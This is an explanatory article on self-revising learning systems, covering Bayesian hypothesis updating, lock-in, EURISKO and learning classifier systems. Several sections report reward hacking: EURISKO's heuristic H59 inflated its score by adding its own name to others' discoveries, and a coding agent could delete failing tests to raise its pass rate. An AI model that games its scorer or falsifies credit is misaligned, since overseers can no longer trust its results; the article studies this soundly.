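# Learning Systems That Revise Their Own Hypotheses from Test Results

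## What a self-revising hypothesis store is

A self-revising hypothesis store is a collection of rules, models, notes or program code that holds what a learning system currently treats as true or how it acts, and that the system can change based on results. The idea comes from symbolic artificial intelligence. EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s, stored its rules of thumb as code that it could edit. Most current examples are agents built on large language models, programs in which a language model chooses actions and calls software tools. Their stores may hold a page of written lessons or the agent's own source code. Systems differ much more in what they store than in how they revise it.

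A program needs more than a memory to qualify as a self-revising hypothesis store. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a record only if it takes part in updating and later reuse. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) adds that the changes must come from the agent's own history or feedback and must aim at better future performance. A log file that no program reads back meets neither paper's criteria. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, also exclude the running transcript of a task, because the agent typically discards it when the task ends.

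### The test-and-revise cycle

Ren and colleagues write self-improvement as a step with two phases. First the agent runs in its present configuration and produces a learning signal, such as a record of successes and failures. Then an update rule turns that signal into a new configuration. In slightly simplified notation,

Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁, …, Aₜ; E(Aₜ, Cₜ)),

where Aₜ is the configuration at step t, Cₜ the tasks it faces, E the run and U the update. Earlier configurations appear in the formula as well as the present one, and a later update may undo a change.

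For a hypothesis store, it helps to divide the cycle into smaller steps. The system uses a stored hypothesis and observes the test outcome, such as whether a prediction came true or a reward arrived. It then assigns credit and changes the store. An evaluator inside or outside the system turns outcomes into scores, and a reinforcement feedback rule determines how much those scores raise or lower an entry's standing.

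Credit assignment means deciding which stored hypotheses to credit or blame for an outcome that many of them helped to produce. Suppose a game-playing program applies twelve rules in winning a game. Crediting all twelve equally strengthens rules that did nothing or did harm, while crediting only the last ignores the earlier moves that made it possible. No general solution exists, and much of the difference between designs is in how they assign credit.

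A store can change an entry by reweighting, rewriting or deleting it. Suppose an entry reads "retry the request after a timeout" and has a strength of 0.7. Reweighting changes only the strength, perhaps to 0.6. Rewriting changes the text, perhaps to "retry after a timeout, but at most twice". Deletion removes the entry. *ReCreate* (2026) similarly describes memory methods for agents as decisions about what to store, revise and discard. After a reweighting, the entry's track record still applies. After a rewrite, the track record describes the old text, and the designer has to decide whether to apply it to the new text. Deletion is strictly an extreme rewrite, but it is named separately because no further outcomes arrive for the entry afterward.

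### The fixed store as a baseline

The simplest store holds a fixed set of hypotheses, and the system learns only by reweighting them. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the result's probability under the first hypothesis to its probability under the second.

Two hypotheses about a method start at odds of 1 to 1. The method succeeds 50 percent of the time under the first and 80 percent under the second. Ten trials then produce eight successes and two failures. The probability of that particular sequence is 0.5¹⁰, about 0.00098, under the first hypothesis and 0.8⁸ × 0.2², about 0.0067, under the second. The odds are now about 6.9 to 1 for the second hypothesis, or a probability of 87 percent.

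This procedure does not discard any hypothesis. The 50 percent hypothesis keeps its remaining 13 percent, and each further failure multiplies its odds by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, so three failures in a row would make it the more probable hypothesis again. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) starts from the guarantee that if the true hypothesis is in the store at the outset, the store's forecasts converge on the true probabilities with probability 1. The guarantee does not hold if the true hypothesis is missing, and it cannot be added later under the standard rule, because a hypothesis formulated after the start has probability 0 and keeps it whatever the test results are.

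### Hypotheses that arrive after the data

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate the gap with a food inspector. She orders five dishes to find out whether a kitchen takes precautions against Salmonella. Each dish has a 1 percent chance of being infected if it does, and a 20 percent chance if it does not. All five test positive. She then thinks of a third possibility, that her test strips are contaminated and would turn positive on anything. This is a sensible idea, but Bayes' rule has no step for introducing a new hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore add a second rule. The store includes a "catch-all" that stands for every hypothesis nobody has yet formulated. A new hypothesis is taken out of the catch-all, and the odds among the old hypotheses stay the same.

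This lets new hypotheses in, but it leaves the problem of how much old data should count in their favour. In the ten-trial example, the system might write a hypothesis that simply lists the ten outcomes in order. That hypothesis gives the data probability 1, which is 149 times the probability under the 80 percent hypothesis. If it starts with a probability of only 1 percent and the two older hypotheses split the rest evenly, Bayes' rule raises it to 72 percent. Yet it has predicted nothing, and whatever it implies about trial eleven is arbitrary. The system has used the same ten trials both to write the hypothesis and to score it.

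*Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down all hundred results in advance, including heads for the last, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Both now have the same hypothesis and the same 99 results supporting it, but the second person seems far more likely to be right about the hundredth flip. Maher's explanation is that 99 correct predictions are evidence of a reliable method of prediction, while reciting 99 known results is not.

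Data can sometimes support a hypothesis built from them. In Howson's counterexample, from the same entry, someone draws many tickets with replacement from an urn of black and white tickets, notes the share of black ones, and proposes that the urn holds about that share. The draws support the proposal very well, even though it was based on them. In Mayo's simpler example, someone averages the exam scores of a class and proposes the result as the class average, a hypothesis that could hardly fit the scores if it were false. The perfect fit in the list of ten outcomes gives no such support, because the same recipe would have produced it whatever the method's real rate of success. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, attribute the problem to overfitting, which means matching the accidents of a sample along with its pattern. They consider fitting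 a theory to known data a mistake only when nothing in the procedure guards against overfitting.

One such guard is a penalty on complexity. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes an idealised store that already contains every reasonable hypothesis H, each with a starting weight of 2^(−K(H)), where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses H. Spelling out ten yes-or-no outcomes takes about ten bits, so the list starts at a disadvantage of roughly 1,000 to 1, which more than cancels its 149-fold advantage. Such a store never needs additions, and *Logical Induction* (2016) points out that a Bayesian reasoner who tracks all possible hypotheses at all times never finds a new one in a burst of insight. But no computer can hold such a store, and no program can compute K in general, so real systems must do without the guarantee and invent hypotheses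 as they go.

Sterkenburg and de Heide offer a more practical guard. They treat a newcomer as if it had given all past data exactly the probability that the whole store gave those data, so the old trials don't change the newcomer's own probability. In the example, the list enters at 1 percent and stays there until trial eleven, its first real test. Sterkenburg and de Heide are this strict because they proved that laxer rules can fail forever. Suppose a method really succeeds 90 percent of the time and the store already contains this true hypothesis. If new hypotheses keep arriving that each forecast certain failure on the next trial, and each receives somewhat more than 10 percent of the total probability, the store's forecast of failure will rise above the true 10 percent again and again, however much data accumulates. Credit for old data makes this easy, because after only ten trials a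 newcomer that fits them perfectly can rise from about 1 in 200 to above 10 percent.

So a new hypothesis needs new data. A held-out test meets this requirement because its cases played no part in producing or selecting the hypothesis, at least until the system has consulted it so often that those cases begin to shape the store. The rule is a little strict for the food inspector, whose five positive strips were good grounds for suspicion, but it only requires her to dip one more strip in clean water.

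### Lock-in and the hot stove effect

Deleting a hypothesis is dangerous because a system usually gets new data about it only while still using it. Suppose a method succeeds 60 percent of the time and every alternative does worse. A system that tries the method once and drops it permanently if that trial fails has a 40 percent chance of losing its best method. It will never discover the mistake, because it collects no more evidence about the method. The result is lock-in, a stable state in which a wrong hypothesis (here, that the method is no good) survives because the system no longer runs the tests that would refute it.

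If the system drops a method only when its first three trials all fail, the probability of losing the method that succeeds 60 percent of the time falls to 0.4³, or 0.064. But this rule also keeps bad methods more often. A method that succeeds only 20 percent of the time survives the one-trial rule with probability 0.2 and the three-trial rule with probability 0.488. If the system also drops methods after any later run of three failures, it eventually drops even the 60 percent method, after about 24 trials on average.

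Denrell and March (2001) described the general form of this result in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* and called it the "hot stove effect". A learner that repeats what has worked is biased against alternatives that at first look worse than they are, and the bias is strongest against risky and novel alternatives. They show that slower or less precise adaptation weakens the bias but also makes the learner more likely to persist with alternatives that really are poor.

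Deleting an entry is the extreme case of sampling it less often, and Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that sampling a disfavoured option less often is enough to produce the bias. In his example, payoffs vary around a true mean of zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected average of all the samples is −0.141, and the average is negative 58.7 percent of the time. This happens because the later samples dilute a positive first average more than a negative one. Ten more samples shrink a first average of +1 to an expected 1/6, while one more sample shrinks a first average of −1 only to an expected −2/3. Bayesian learners do better because their beliefs are correct on average, but in a comparable set-up 53.4 percent of them end up believing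 that the mean is negative when only half of the true means are. The bias fades as the learner takes more samples, so it persists for a deleted entry, which is never sampled again.

Language models can fall into the same trap when they choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) uses the term "suffix failure" for runs in which the model never picks the best option again after some early round, so a longer run cannot help. In some configurations, the model never picked the best option in the second half of at least 15 percent of runs. Training does not necessarily prevent this. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that models trained on such choice tasks permanently abandoned the best option more often than the same kind of model did before training.

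### Drift and reward hacking

A locked-in store has stopped changing when it should not have. Drift is the opposite problem, in which revisions that each looked justified gradually move the store away from what is true or intended. Suppose the note about timeouts happens to help with a server error, and the system rewrites it as "retry after any error". That also works a few times, and the note becomes "repeat any request until a confirmation arrives". Then one day confirmations are slow, and the agent orders the same printer forty times. Each edit followed a success, but together the edits produced an overgeneral rule, one that also covers situations where it is wrong.

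In reward hacking (some papers write "objective hacking"), the system raises its score without doing what the designers meant the score to measure. A coding agent scored on the share of tests that pass can raise its score by repairing the program or by deleting the tests that fail. More data doesn't help, because the score really does rise, the edit that raised it gets the credit, and every repetition strengthens the wrong entry. Ren and colleagues cite a 2011 theoretical analysis in which Orseau and Ring counted reward tampering and self-deception among the risks for such agents. Designers can put the evaluator in protected code that the system can't change. This stops the system from tampering with its own scores but doesn't fix a measure that was poor to begin with.

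### How fast to revise

A designer who reduces drift risks increasing lock-in, and vice versa, as a simple update rule shows. Suppose a system keeps an estimate z of a method's success rate and after each trial replaces it with (1 − b)z + bx, where x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and b sets how fast the estimate changes. The estimate starts at the true value of 0.6, and the system deletes the method once the estimate falls below 0.2.

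With b at 0.5, two failures lower the estimate from 0.6 to 0.3 and then to 0.15, and the system deletes the method. This is a quick response if the method has really stopped working. But even if nothing has changed, the first two trials will both fail with probability 0.16, and the system will delete a good method because of bad luck. With b at 0.05, chance alone will almost never push the estimate that low, but a method that has completely stopped working stays in the store for 22 trials. Fast revision responds to noise as readily as to real change, because a single failure looks the same in either case. Which setting does less harm depends on how often the world changes, how much a wasted trial matters, and whether the system can restore deleted entries.

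## EURISKO: heuristics that rewrite heuristics

In the update rule above, a designer fixes the speed of revision in advance and the system never changes it. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wanted a program that would also learn how to revise. He conceived EURISKO in 1976 and took about six years to make it work. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) describes a program that stores concepts from fields such as number theory and circuit design in the same format as the heuristics that create and alter them. A heuristic is a rule of thumb with conditions and actions, written here in Lisp, a programming language in which one program can easily edit another. Because of this shared format, a heuristic can revise other heuristics or itself.

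Lenat developed EURISKO in response to the limits of AM (Automated Mathematician), a program he wrote for his doctorate. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and a fixed set of 243 heuristics. One heuristic was to study extreme cases, and by applying it to divisors AM arrived at the prime numbers. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's account that draws on an interview with Lenat, reports that after AM's first 200 discoveries, the share of good concepts among its new ones fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent. AM was soon defining numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets did not suit the arithmetic that AM had built from sets. He added some new heuristics by hand, and the share of good concepts rose slightly.

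AM could add concepts but not heuristics. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat (1983) describes the longer cycle he wanted AM's successor, EURISKO, to follow. The program gathers examples of a new concept, looks for regularities, tests conjectures by experiment and defines new terms that make the best conjectures shorter to state. It also occasionally writes new heuristics from hindsight and, more rarely, changes the format in which it stores knowledge.

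### Units, slots and Worth

Every entry in EURISKO's store is a unit, a named record with labelled fields called slots. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a space war game, has slots for the classes the gun belongs to, the damage it does and the person or heuristic that created the unit. Each kind of slot also has its own unit. Many units have a Worth, a number from 0 to 1000 that test outcomes raise or lower.

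The energy gun has two such numbers. The Worth slot rates energy guns as equipment for ships. It began at 500 and fell to 100 over many simulated battles, because a ship could carry enough armour to make energy guns harmless, and ships that relied on them kept losing. The MyWorth slot rates the unit as an object of study. EURISKO once looked for analogies between the energy gun and other weapons, found little, and lowered MyWorth from 500 to 400. Lenat gives no formula for the size of these changes.

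EURISKO's move away from energy guns also shows how credit assignment can go wrong without anyone noticing. Energy guns cannot hit anything at long range, and EURISKO concluded that a weapon useless at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. The guns actually failed because they could not pierce armour. Lenat still thought the heuristic was good, and it may have been in this game, but it would mislead a designer who had a short-range weapon that could pierce armour.

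EURISKO chooses what to do next from agendas. Each broad topic, such as games or number theory, has its own agenda, a ranked list of tasks with the reasons for doing them. The program chooses a topic, then a task, then the heuristics that might help with it. Other things being equal, it prefers heuristics with a higher Worth. Before starting the top task, it rechecks the reasons for doing it, since they may no longer hold, and puts the task back if its rating drops below that of the next one. After working on a task, the program reviews the outcome. If the task failed, it usually returns to the agenda along with new tasks that might make it achievable.

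### How one heuristic was rewritten

H12 was a heuristic with a long record of use. Another heuristic was to generalise any operator that had often succeeded, so EURISKO added the task of finding generalisations of H12 to an agenda. Like other heuristics, H12 had a quick test for whether it might be relevant and a stricter test for whether it was. The conditions in its quick test were joined by AND. A third heuristic changed the AND to OR, so that any one condition was enough, and stored the result as a new unit, H12′.

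H12′ passed the quick test much more often than H12 had, but it passed the strict test no more often. The quick test took about as long to run as before. The rewrite had therefore only added false alarms, so EURISKO deleted H12′.

The program then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One forbade replacing AND by OR in any condition of a heuristic. Another forbade generalising the quick test at all, and a third forbade changing the main connective in any slot. All fitted the one known failure equally well, and most were bound to be overgeneral, so EURISKO gave each only some chance of being followed and kept detailed records of how it performed. The first rule and a variant of the second eventually became permanent.

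This is a sensible way to treat hypotheses built from old data, because the rules made permanent had also been tested on new cases. The partial chance also guards against lock-in, since the program sometimes ignores a ban and can then discover that the ban is wrong. Lenat does not report the chances he used or the records behind the final choice, so its quality is hard to judge.

In Lisp programming, EURISKO tried to generalise code by dropping parts of an AND, which often caused errors. It arrived at the rule that some ANDs mean "do in sequence" while others have parts that could run in any order, and that only the second kind are good candidates for dropping parts. For example, if a program checks that a file exists AND reads its first line, dropping the check may cause a crash when the program tries to read the file.

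### Why small pieces of code mattered

For several years, Lenat had terrible results when he applied heuristics to heuristics, although much the same method had worked for AM. He attributes AM's success to luck in its subject, because Lisp and mathematics are so closely related that small random edits to AM's code often produced sensible mathematics. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short Lisp program that tests whether something is an example of the concept. The program for "set of sets", for instance, checks that an object is a set and that each of its members is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" in both places gives a test for lists of lists, which is also a meaningful concept.

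Each heuristic at first had one IF slot and one THEN slot. Many of these slots held more than a page of code, and a random edit to that much code usually breaks it. Lenat's group gradually split the code into dozens of specialised slots. For example, many heuristics printed a message near the end of their run, so the group created a slot for final messages and moved the printing commands there. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and edits began to produce a high percentage of useful heuristics. EURISKO could also add new kinds of slot, and on average it added one for every seven heuristics it found.

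Lenat and Brown argue in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that if so much depends on the choice of representation, it is unclear where the meaning of the discovered concepts resides. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) goes further and treats much of AM's apparent inventiveness as an artefact of its encoding. It recommends testing such claims by ablation, removing a component and checking whether the gain disappears. Lenat reports no such test for the new slots. He reports how much the code shrank but not the success rates before and after, and other parts of the program changed during the same six years. The explanation is still plausible because it accounts for AM's success, AM's decline as its definitions grew to half a page, and the early failures with heuristics.

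### The Traveller fleets

EURISKO became famous through the Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments of the war game Traveller, in which each player designed a fleet of spaceships within a budget of a trillion credits and then fought other fleets. A ship had about 50 parameters, a fleet could hold up to 100 ships, and the rules ran to more than 100 pages. Lenat added 146 units to EURISKO by hand to describe weapons, kinds of damage and how a battle runs. He also supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, close to what most human entrants would bring. The game's designers had modelled the problem with linear programming and had also settled on about 20 giant ships.

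After each simulated battle, EURISKO identified the differences between the two fleets and proposed many general rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against recorded battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, then simulated battles between them. This is a much better way to assign credit than crediting everything the winner did. If fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the program kept all the rules involved at a somewhat lower Worth and tried a very different design.

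Lenat puts the computing time at 1,300 hours, and Johnson puts the number of battles at about 10,000. The fleets drifted towards more, smaller ships with heavier armour. This led to a general heuristic that the right choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. The final fleet had 96 of a possible 100 ships, and 75 of them were slow, heavily armoured missile ships with an agility of 2, just above the minimum.

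In a typical battle at the 1981 tournament in San Mateo, California, about 20 large ships faced these 96. EURISKO lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire, and its opponent lost 5. After the second exchange EURISKO had 70 ships left and its opponent had 11. After the fourth they had 46 and 1. EURISKO also had a boat in reserve that nothing could hit. In one simulated battle, a lifeboat had outlived the rest of its fleet for that reason, and the program turned the accident into a design rule. Such a boat could hold the front line alone while every other ship withdrew for repairs. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who did some calculations and surrendered.

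The organisers then prohibited repairs during battle. Lenat says that this made EURISKO's specific design rules largely illegal or useless, but that most of its general heuristics still held. The 1982 fleet, which consisted mostly of very fast ships without armour, also won. This was the closest the project came to a held-out test, because EURISKO had learned the general heuristics under one set of rules and used them under another. The test was imperfect because the program also had time to search under the new rules before the tournament.

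Lenat describes the program's findings as unrealistic loopholes and accidental interactions among the rules, with little application to real ships. Under one rule, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave each a crew of 101. The first hit left 100, so the ship could fight as before.

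Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the purpose of the score. Lenat wanted to win a tournament, so a simulator that followed the tournament's rules measured the right thing. A navy that used the same simulator to plan real ships would have ended up with absurd designs. Lenat makes a similar point about physics in his companion paper, where he says that a program that experiments inside a Newtonian simulator can rediscover Newton's laws but never Einstein's.

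### Two heuristics that went wrong

EURISKO's most instructive failure was H59, one of the first heuristics it wrote. H59's Worth soon climbed to 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but could not at first see what made H59 so valuable. After watching it closely, he found that whenever a conjecture with a high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

The trick worked because EURISKO credited heuristics for the good things they had produced, and it identified the producer by the recorded name. Those names were stored in ordinary slots, which heuristics could edit. H59 contributed to none of the conjectures credited to it, yet its record looked better than that of any heuristic that had earned its credit, because it chose conjectures after their Worth was known. Every new success by another heuristic raised H59's rating too, a pure form of reward hacking. *Beyond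 Fixed Representations* describes such heuristics as parasites on the criterion that scored them.

A rule against false claims, if kept in the store, is one more unit that another heuristic can rewrite, delete or lower in Worth. A second rule to guard the first has the same weakness. Lenat reasoned that the heuristics could reach any safeguard he put in EURISKO's code, since they had full access to it. He found this kind of manipulation particularly hard to prevent and finally added a small layer of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify.

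The protected layer was a retreat from the original design, in which EURISKO could revise everything, including the control loop. It stops the regress because no heuristic can edit it. Lenat doesn't list what the layer contained or say whether variants of H59 appeared afterwards.

The other failure began with what Lenat calls a daring but ill-advised experiment. EURISKO produced a heuristic according to which all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. Because that heuristic was also machine-made, it deleted itself early on, and the deletions stopped.

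The store survived only because of the order in which the heuristic deleted entries. If the heuristic had been last on its own list, it would have deleted every other heuristic that EURISKO had written before deleting itself. Putting the scores behind protected code would not have helped, because the heuristic could do this damage without false credit. A limit on how much any one entry could delete, or a backup from the day before, would have been more useful.

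### How much of the work was EURISKO's

After about every 12 hours of EURISKO's machine time, usually in the morning after a night's run, Lenat reviewed the results of the fleet work. He removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. Both the simulator and Lenat had therefore evaluated the heuristics that won the tournaments. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit and the program 40 percent, and added that neither could have won without the other.

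No experiment supports that division. Lenat did not report a run without his own editing, or a run of ordinary random search with the same computing time. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet, so other people could arrive at the basic design. The closest thing to a comparison comes from a different task, a simulation of animal evolution, where Lenat says progress was almost nil with random mutations and quick when heuristics guided them.

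Lenat's results elsewhere were more modest. In mathematics, EURISKO considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours, and 200 of them proved interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful heuristic specific to mathematics. When the program edited its own code, it sometimes replaced EQUAL, a Lisp test for whether two structures have the same contents, with the faster EQ, which in general tests whether they are the same object. Most of these replacements introduced bugs, though a few were improvements. Lenat also made the control loop editable so that EURISKO could improve it, but he reports that changes to it always resulted in bugs. The program could revise its heuristics and slots, but it never successfully edited the improvement procedure itself, as some later agents attempt to do.

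Some outside evidence supports the tournament story. In *HG Starships*, a collection of 1995 mailing-list messages by Munn, Clark and colleagues, Clark reports that the game's magazine printed the winning 1981 fleet without mentioning a computer. The listing has 96 ships, with 75 in the main class, as Lenat says. At 11,100 tons each, the ships in that class were small only by the game's standards. They carried crews of 131, so the trick with 101 people must belong to some other design.

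Other details are less certain. *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's blog post, lists three separate competitions in 1981 with three winners and no play-off, which weakens Lenat's claim to have become the top-ranked player in the United States. In *Eurisko and TCS*, a player who signs as Pete judges that the 1981 fleet followed the written rules, though he thinks the lifeboat tactic should have been disallowed. Another participant objects that nothing in the rules permits a fleet to destroy its own damaged ships, another tactic credited to EURISKO. Neither Pete nor the hobbyist could find a listing of the 1982 fleet, so the description of it relies on Lenat's account.

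Accounts also differ on why Lenat stopped competing. He told Johnson that the organisers threatened to discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won again in 1983. In *Eurisko & Trillion Credit Squadron Tournaments*, a discussion opened by doomhunk, players recall that the organisers persuaded him to stay away but did not ban him. One player seems to remember that the organisers announced the yearly rule settings several years in advance, but he does not know whether any changes were a response to EURISKO. The players were writing long after the events, and none of them denies that Lenat won twice.

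### The recovered source code

For four decades nobody outside Lenat's circle could examine the program. He did not publish the source code, and later said he had kept no copy. In November 2023, after Lenat's death, White_Flame described in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* how a search for file names from Lenat's dissertation led to his old Stanford files in SAILDART, a public archive. The files were password-protected while he was alive. They include AM, EURISKO and material related to Traveller, although the last two are harder to separate from the files around them.

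The code runs in Medley Interlisp, a revival of the Lisp system that Lenat used, and seveno4's repository *EURISKO* gives instructions for compiling and starting it. Anyone can now read the heuristics and watch the program work, which settles the doubt about whether such a program existed. However, the repository reports no results, such as a rediscovered H59, a repeat of the H12 episode or a winning fleet.

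*Executable Archaeology* (2026) reconstructs and runs the original code of the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic. EURISKO still seems to lack a published study of this kind, and it would be harder to reconstruct. Lenat ran the fleet simulations on Xerox machines, so the Stanford files may not be the version that designed the fleets. Even the right version would be missing the heuristics he deleted and rewarded each morning, and he estimated that he did more of the work than the program did.

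## Learning classifier systems: rules that compete for credit

In EURISKO, a heuristic could collect credit just by adding its own name to a record. In learning classifier systems, which John Holland of the University of Michigan introduced in the 1970s, a rule instead receives credit from the environment or from other rules, and it must give up some of its credit for every chance to act.

The store is a population of if-then rules called classifiers. In the basic version, a situation is a string of 0s and 1s, and a rule's condition is a string of the same length that may also contain #, which matches either value. For example, the condition 1#0 matches both 100 and 110. Each rule has a strength, which is both its current credit and its score. Strong rules act more often, and the system breeds new rules from them.

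### The bucket brigade

A reward often arrives long after the move that made it possible. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, passes it back by treating each rule as a middleman. All rules whose conditions match the current messages make a bid,

bid = c × r × s,

where s is the rule's strength, r the number of positions in its condition that are not #, and c a constant well below 1, such as 1/8. The highest bidders act. Each pays its bid to the rules that posted the messages it responded to, and the environment pays the rules that are active when a reward arrives.

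Suppose a robot earns 100 points by walking through a door. Rule X opens the door and posts a message, and rule Y responds to the message by walking through. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength.

| | X pays earlier rule | Y pays X | Reward to Y | X afterwards | Y afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| Second run | 10 | 19 | 100 | 109 | 271 |

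X only breaks even on the first run, because Y pays X before receiving the reward. On the second run Y is stronger and pays more, so X makes a profit of 9. If the runs continue, Y's strength rises towards 1,000, where its bid of 100 equals its income, and X's strength rises to the same level without the system ever having to remember the sequence of moves.

This simplicity makes learning slow. Holland estimates that it takes about n repetitions for a reward to reach a rule n steps back. He suggests speeding this up with a general rule that stays active throughout a plan, such as going home. This rule gains from the reward on arrival because it is still active, and on the next trip it passes part of that gain directly to the rule that started the plan.

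Holland also considers parasites, such as a rule that posts the message "the door is open" without opening the door. If Y checks the door as well as the message, Y does not act, and the parasite loses its bid and gets nothing back. Repeated losses eventually leave it too weak to compete. But if Y's condition required only the message, the parasite would receive Y's bid and the system would walk into the closed door.

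### Breeding rules and exceptions

New rules come from a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection. It picks strong rules as parents, cuts their strings at the same random point and swaps the ends, then occasionally changes a symbol at random. For example, cutting the conditions 11#### and ##00## in the middle produces 11#0## and ##0###. Unlike EURISKO's edits, these changes don't draw on knowledge of what the rules mean, so the search relies almost entirely on the scores for guidance.

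Holland expected this process to produce what he called default hierarchies. A general rule such as "if it has wings, it flies" is often wrong but better than nothing. A more specific rule for penguins bids more, because r is larger, and wins whenever a penguin appears. The general rule also benefits, because it doesn't lose its bid on a case where it would be wrong. A store organised this way needs fewer rules than one that has a separate rule for every case.

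### Why overgeneral rules won

That argument holds only if the exception can win. Suppose states A and B are equally common. In A, action 1 earns a reward of 1,000. In B, action 2 earns 200 and action 1 earns nothing. A rule that always takes action 1 receives 500 on average, while the correct rule for B, "in B, take action 2", can never receive more than 200. The overgeneral rule therefore wins in B, and the system earns nothing there instead of 200. The genetic algorithm also makes more copies of the overgeneral rule, and the correct rule may disappear.

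The larger bids of specific rules do not solve this in the long run. As with X and Y, a rule's strength changes until its bid matches its average income, so the bids approach 500 and 200 however many # symbols the rules contain. A more specific rule reaches the same bid at a lower strength, which gives it fewer offspring.

Adding the correct rule for A, which can bid up to 1,000, helps. If the highest bidder always wins, this rule takes all the reward from A, and the overgeneral rule loses strength in B until its bid drops below 200. But many systems choose the acting rule at random, with probability proportional to strength. This protects against lock-in by giving weak rules further tests, but it also means the system keeps choosing worse rules. QuantEcon's *Genetic Algorithms and Classifier Systems*, a lecture with runnable code, simulates a choice between two options with average rewards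 of 3 and 1. The system picks the better one only 75 percent of the time, however long it runs.

In the example with A and B, the overgeneral rule still gets part of the payoff from A when rules are chosen at random. If strength is the average payoff a rule has received, the overgeneral rule's strength settles at about 270. This is still higher than the correct rule's 200, so the overgeneral rule acts in B about 57 percent of the time.

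*Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* calls such "strong overgeneral" rules the Achilles' heel of systems that rank rules by strength. These rules depend on unequal rewards. If the correct action in B also paid 1,000, the overgeneral rule's 500 would lose. A designer can sometimes equalise the rewards in a single-step task, but *Strength or Accuracy?* shows that the values of actions are unequal in any non-trivial multi-step task. If a future reward loses 10 percent of its value with each step, a correct move ten steps away from 1,000 points is worth 349.

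### XCS and fitness based on accuracy

Strength had been answering two questions at once, how much a rule's action will pay and whether the rule deserves to survive. Stewart Wilson separated them in XCS, which he presented in *Classifier Fitness Based on Accuracy* (1995). Each rule has a prediction p, an error ε and a fitness F. When a payoff P arrives, the system updates the rules that proposed the chosen action:

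p ← p + β(P − p)

ε ← ε + β(|P − p| − ε)

κ = 1 if ε ≤ ε₀, otherwise κ = exp[(ln α)(ε − ε₀)/ε₀]

Here κ is accuracy, β sets the speed of learning, ε₀ is the error that the system tolerates, and α sets how steeply accuracy falls beyond that. This is the 1995 formula. Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown, in *Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins*, trace three successive versions of it. Fitness then moves towards the rule's share of the total accuracy among all the rules that proposed the same action in the same situation:

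F ← F + β(κ/Σκ − F).

With β = 0.2, ε₀ = 10 and α = 0.1, suppose the overgeneral rule starts with a prediction p of 500 and an error ε of 500. State A gives a reward of 1,000. The rule is off by 500, so its error stays at 500 and its prediction rises to 600. State B then gives no reward. The rule is off by 600, so its error rises to 520 and its prediction falls to 480. Both values keep moving around 500. At an error of 500, the rule's accuracy is 0.1 to the power 49, which is practically zero. The correct rule for B predicts 200 with an error of 0, so its accuracy is 1 and its small reward no longer counts against it.

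These two rules propose different actions, so they do not compete for the same fitness. In B, the overgeneral rule competes with "in B, take action 1", which predicts a payoff of 0 and is always accurate. XCS keeps this rule for its accuracy, even though following it earns nothing. To choose an action, XCS averages the predictions for each action, weighted by fitness. In B that gives about 0 for action 1 and 200 for action 2, so the system correctly chooses action 2.

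Fitness is relative, so a bad hypothesis loses its influence only when the store also contains a better one about the same action. Lanzi points out that a rule with no competitors in its situation has high fitness even if it is inaccurate. If the store lacks the rule "in B, take action 1", the overgeneral rule supplies the whole forecast for action 1, which is about 500. XCS then makes the same mistake as the older systems until it produces a competitor.

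### The multiplexer test

Selecting rules for accuracy alone would favour a separate rule for every possible situation. XCS must also favour general rules, and the Boolean multiplexer is the standard test of whether it does. In the six-bit version, the first two bits give an address from 0 to 3, and the correct answer is the value of the data bit at that address. For 100010, the address 10 (binary for 2) selects the third of the four data bits, so the answer is 1. The system receives random strings and typically gets a reward of 1,000 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

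The rule "if 10##1#, answer 1" covers eight of the 64 possible strings and is never wrong. Eight such rules cover all 64, and eight more predict the zero payoff for wrong answers, so 16 rules can replace 128 fully specific ones.

XCS breeds rules within the group that proposed the action just taken, but chooses rules to delete from the whole store. The rule 10##1# belongs to such a group twice as often as the equally accurate 10#01#, so it gets twice as many chances to reproduce. If a further mutation produces 1###1#, the rule becomes overgeneral and its accuracy drops sharply. XCS therefore favours more general rules only until they start making errors. It also uses subsumption, which *X-KAN* (2025) describes as merging similar rules into a single, more general one.

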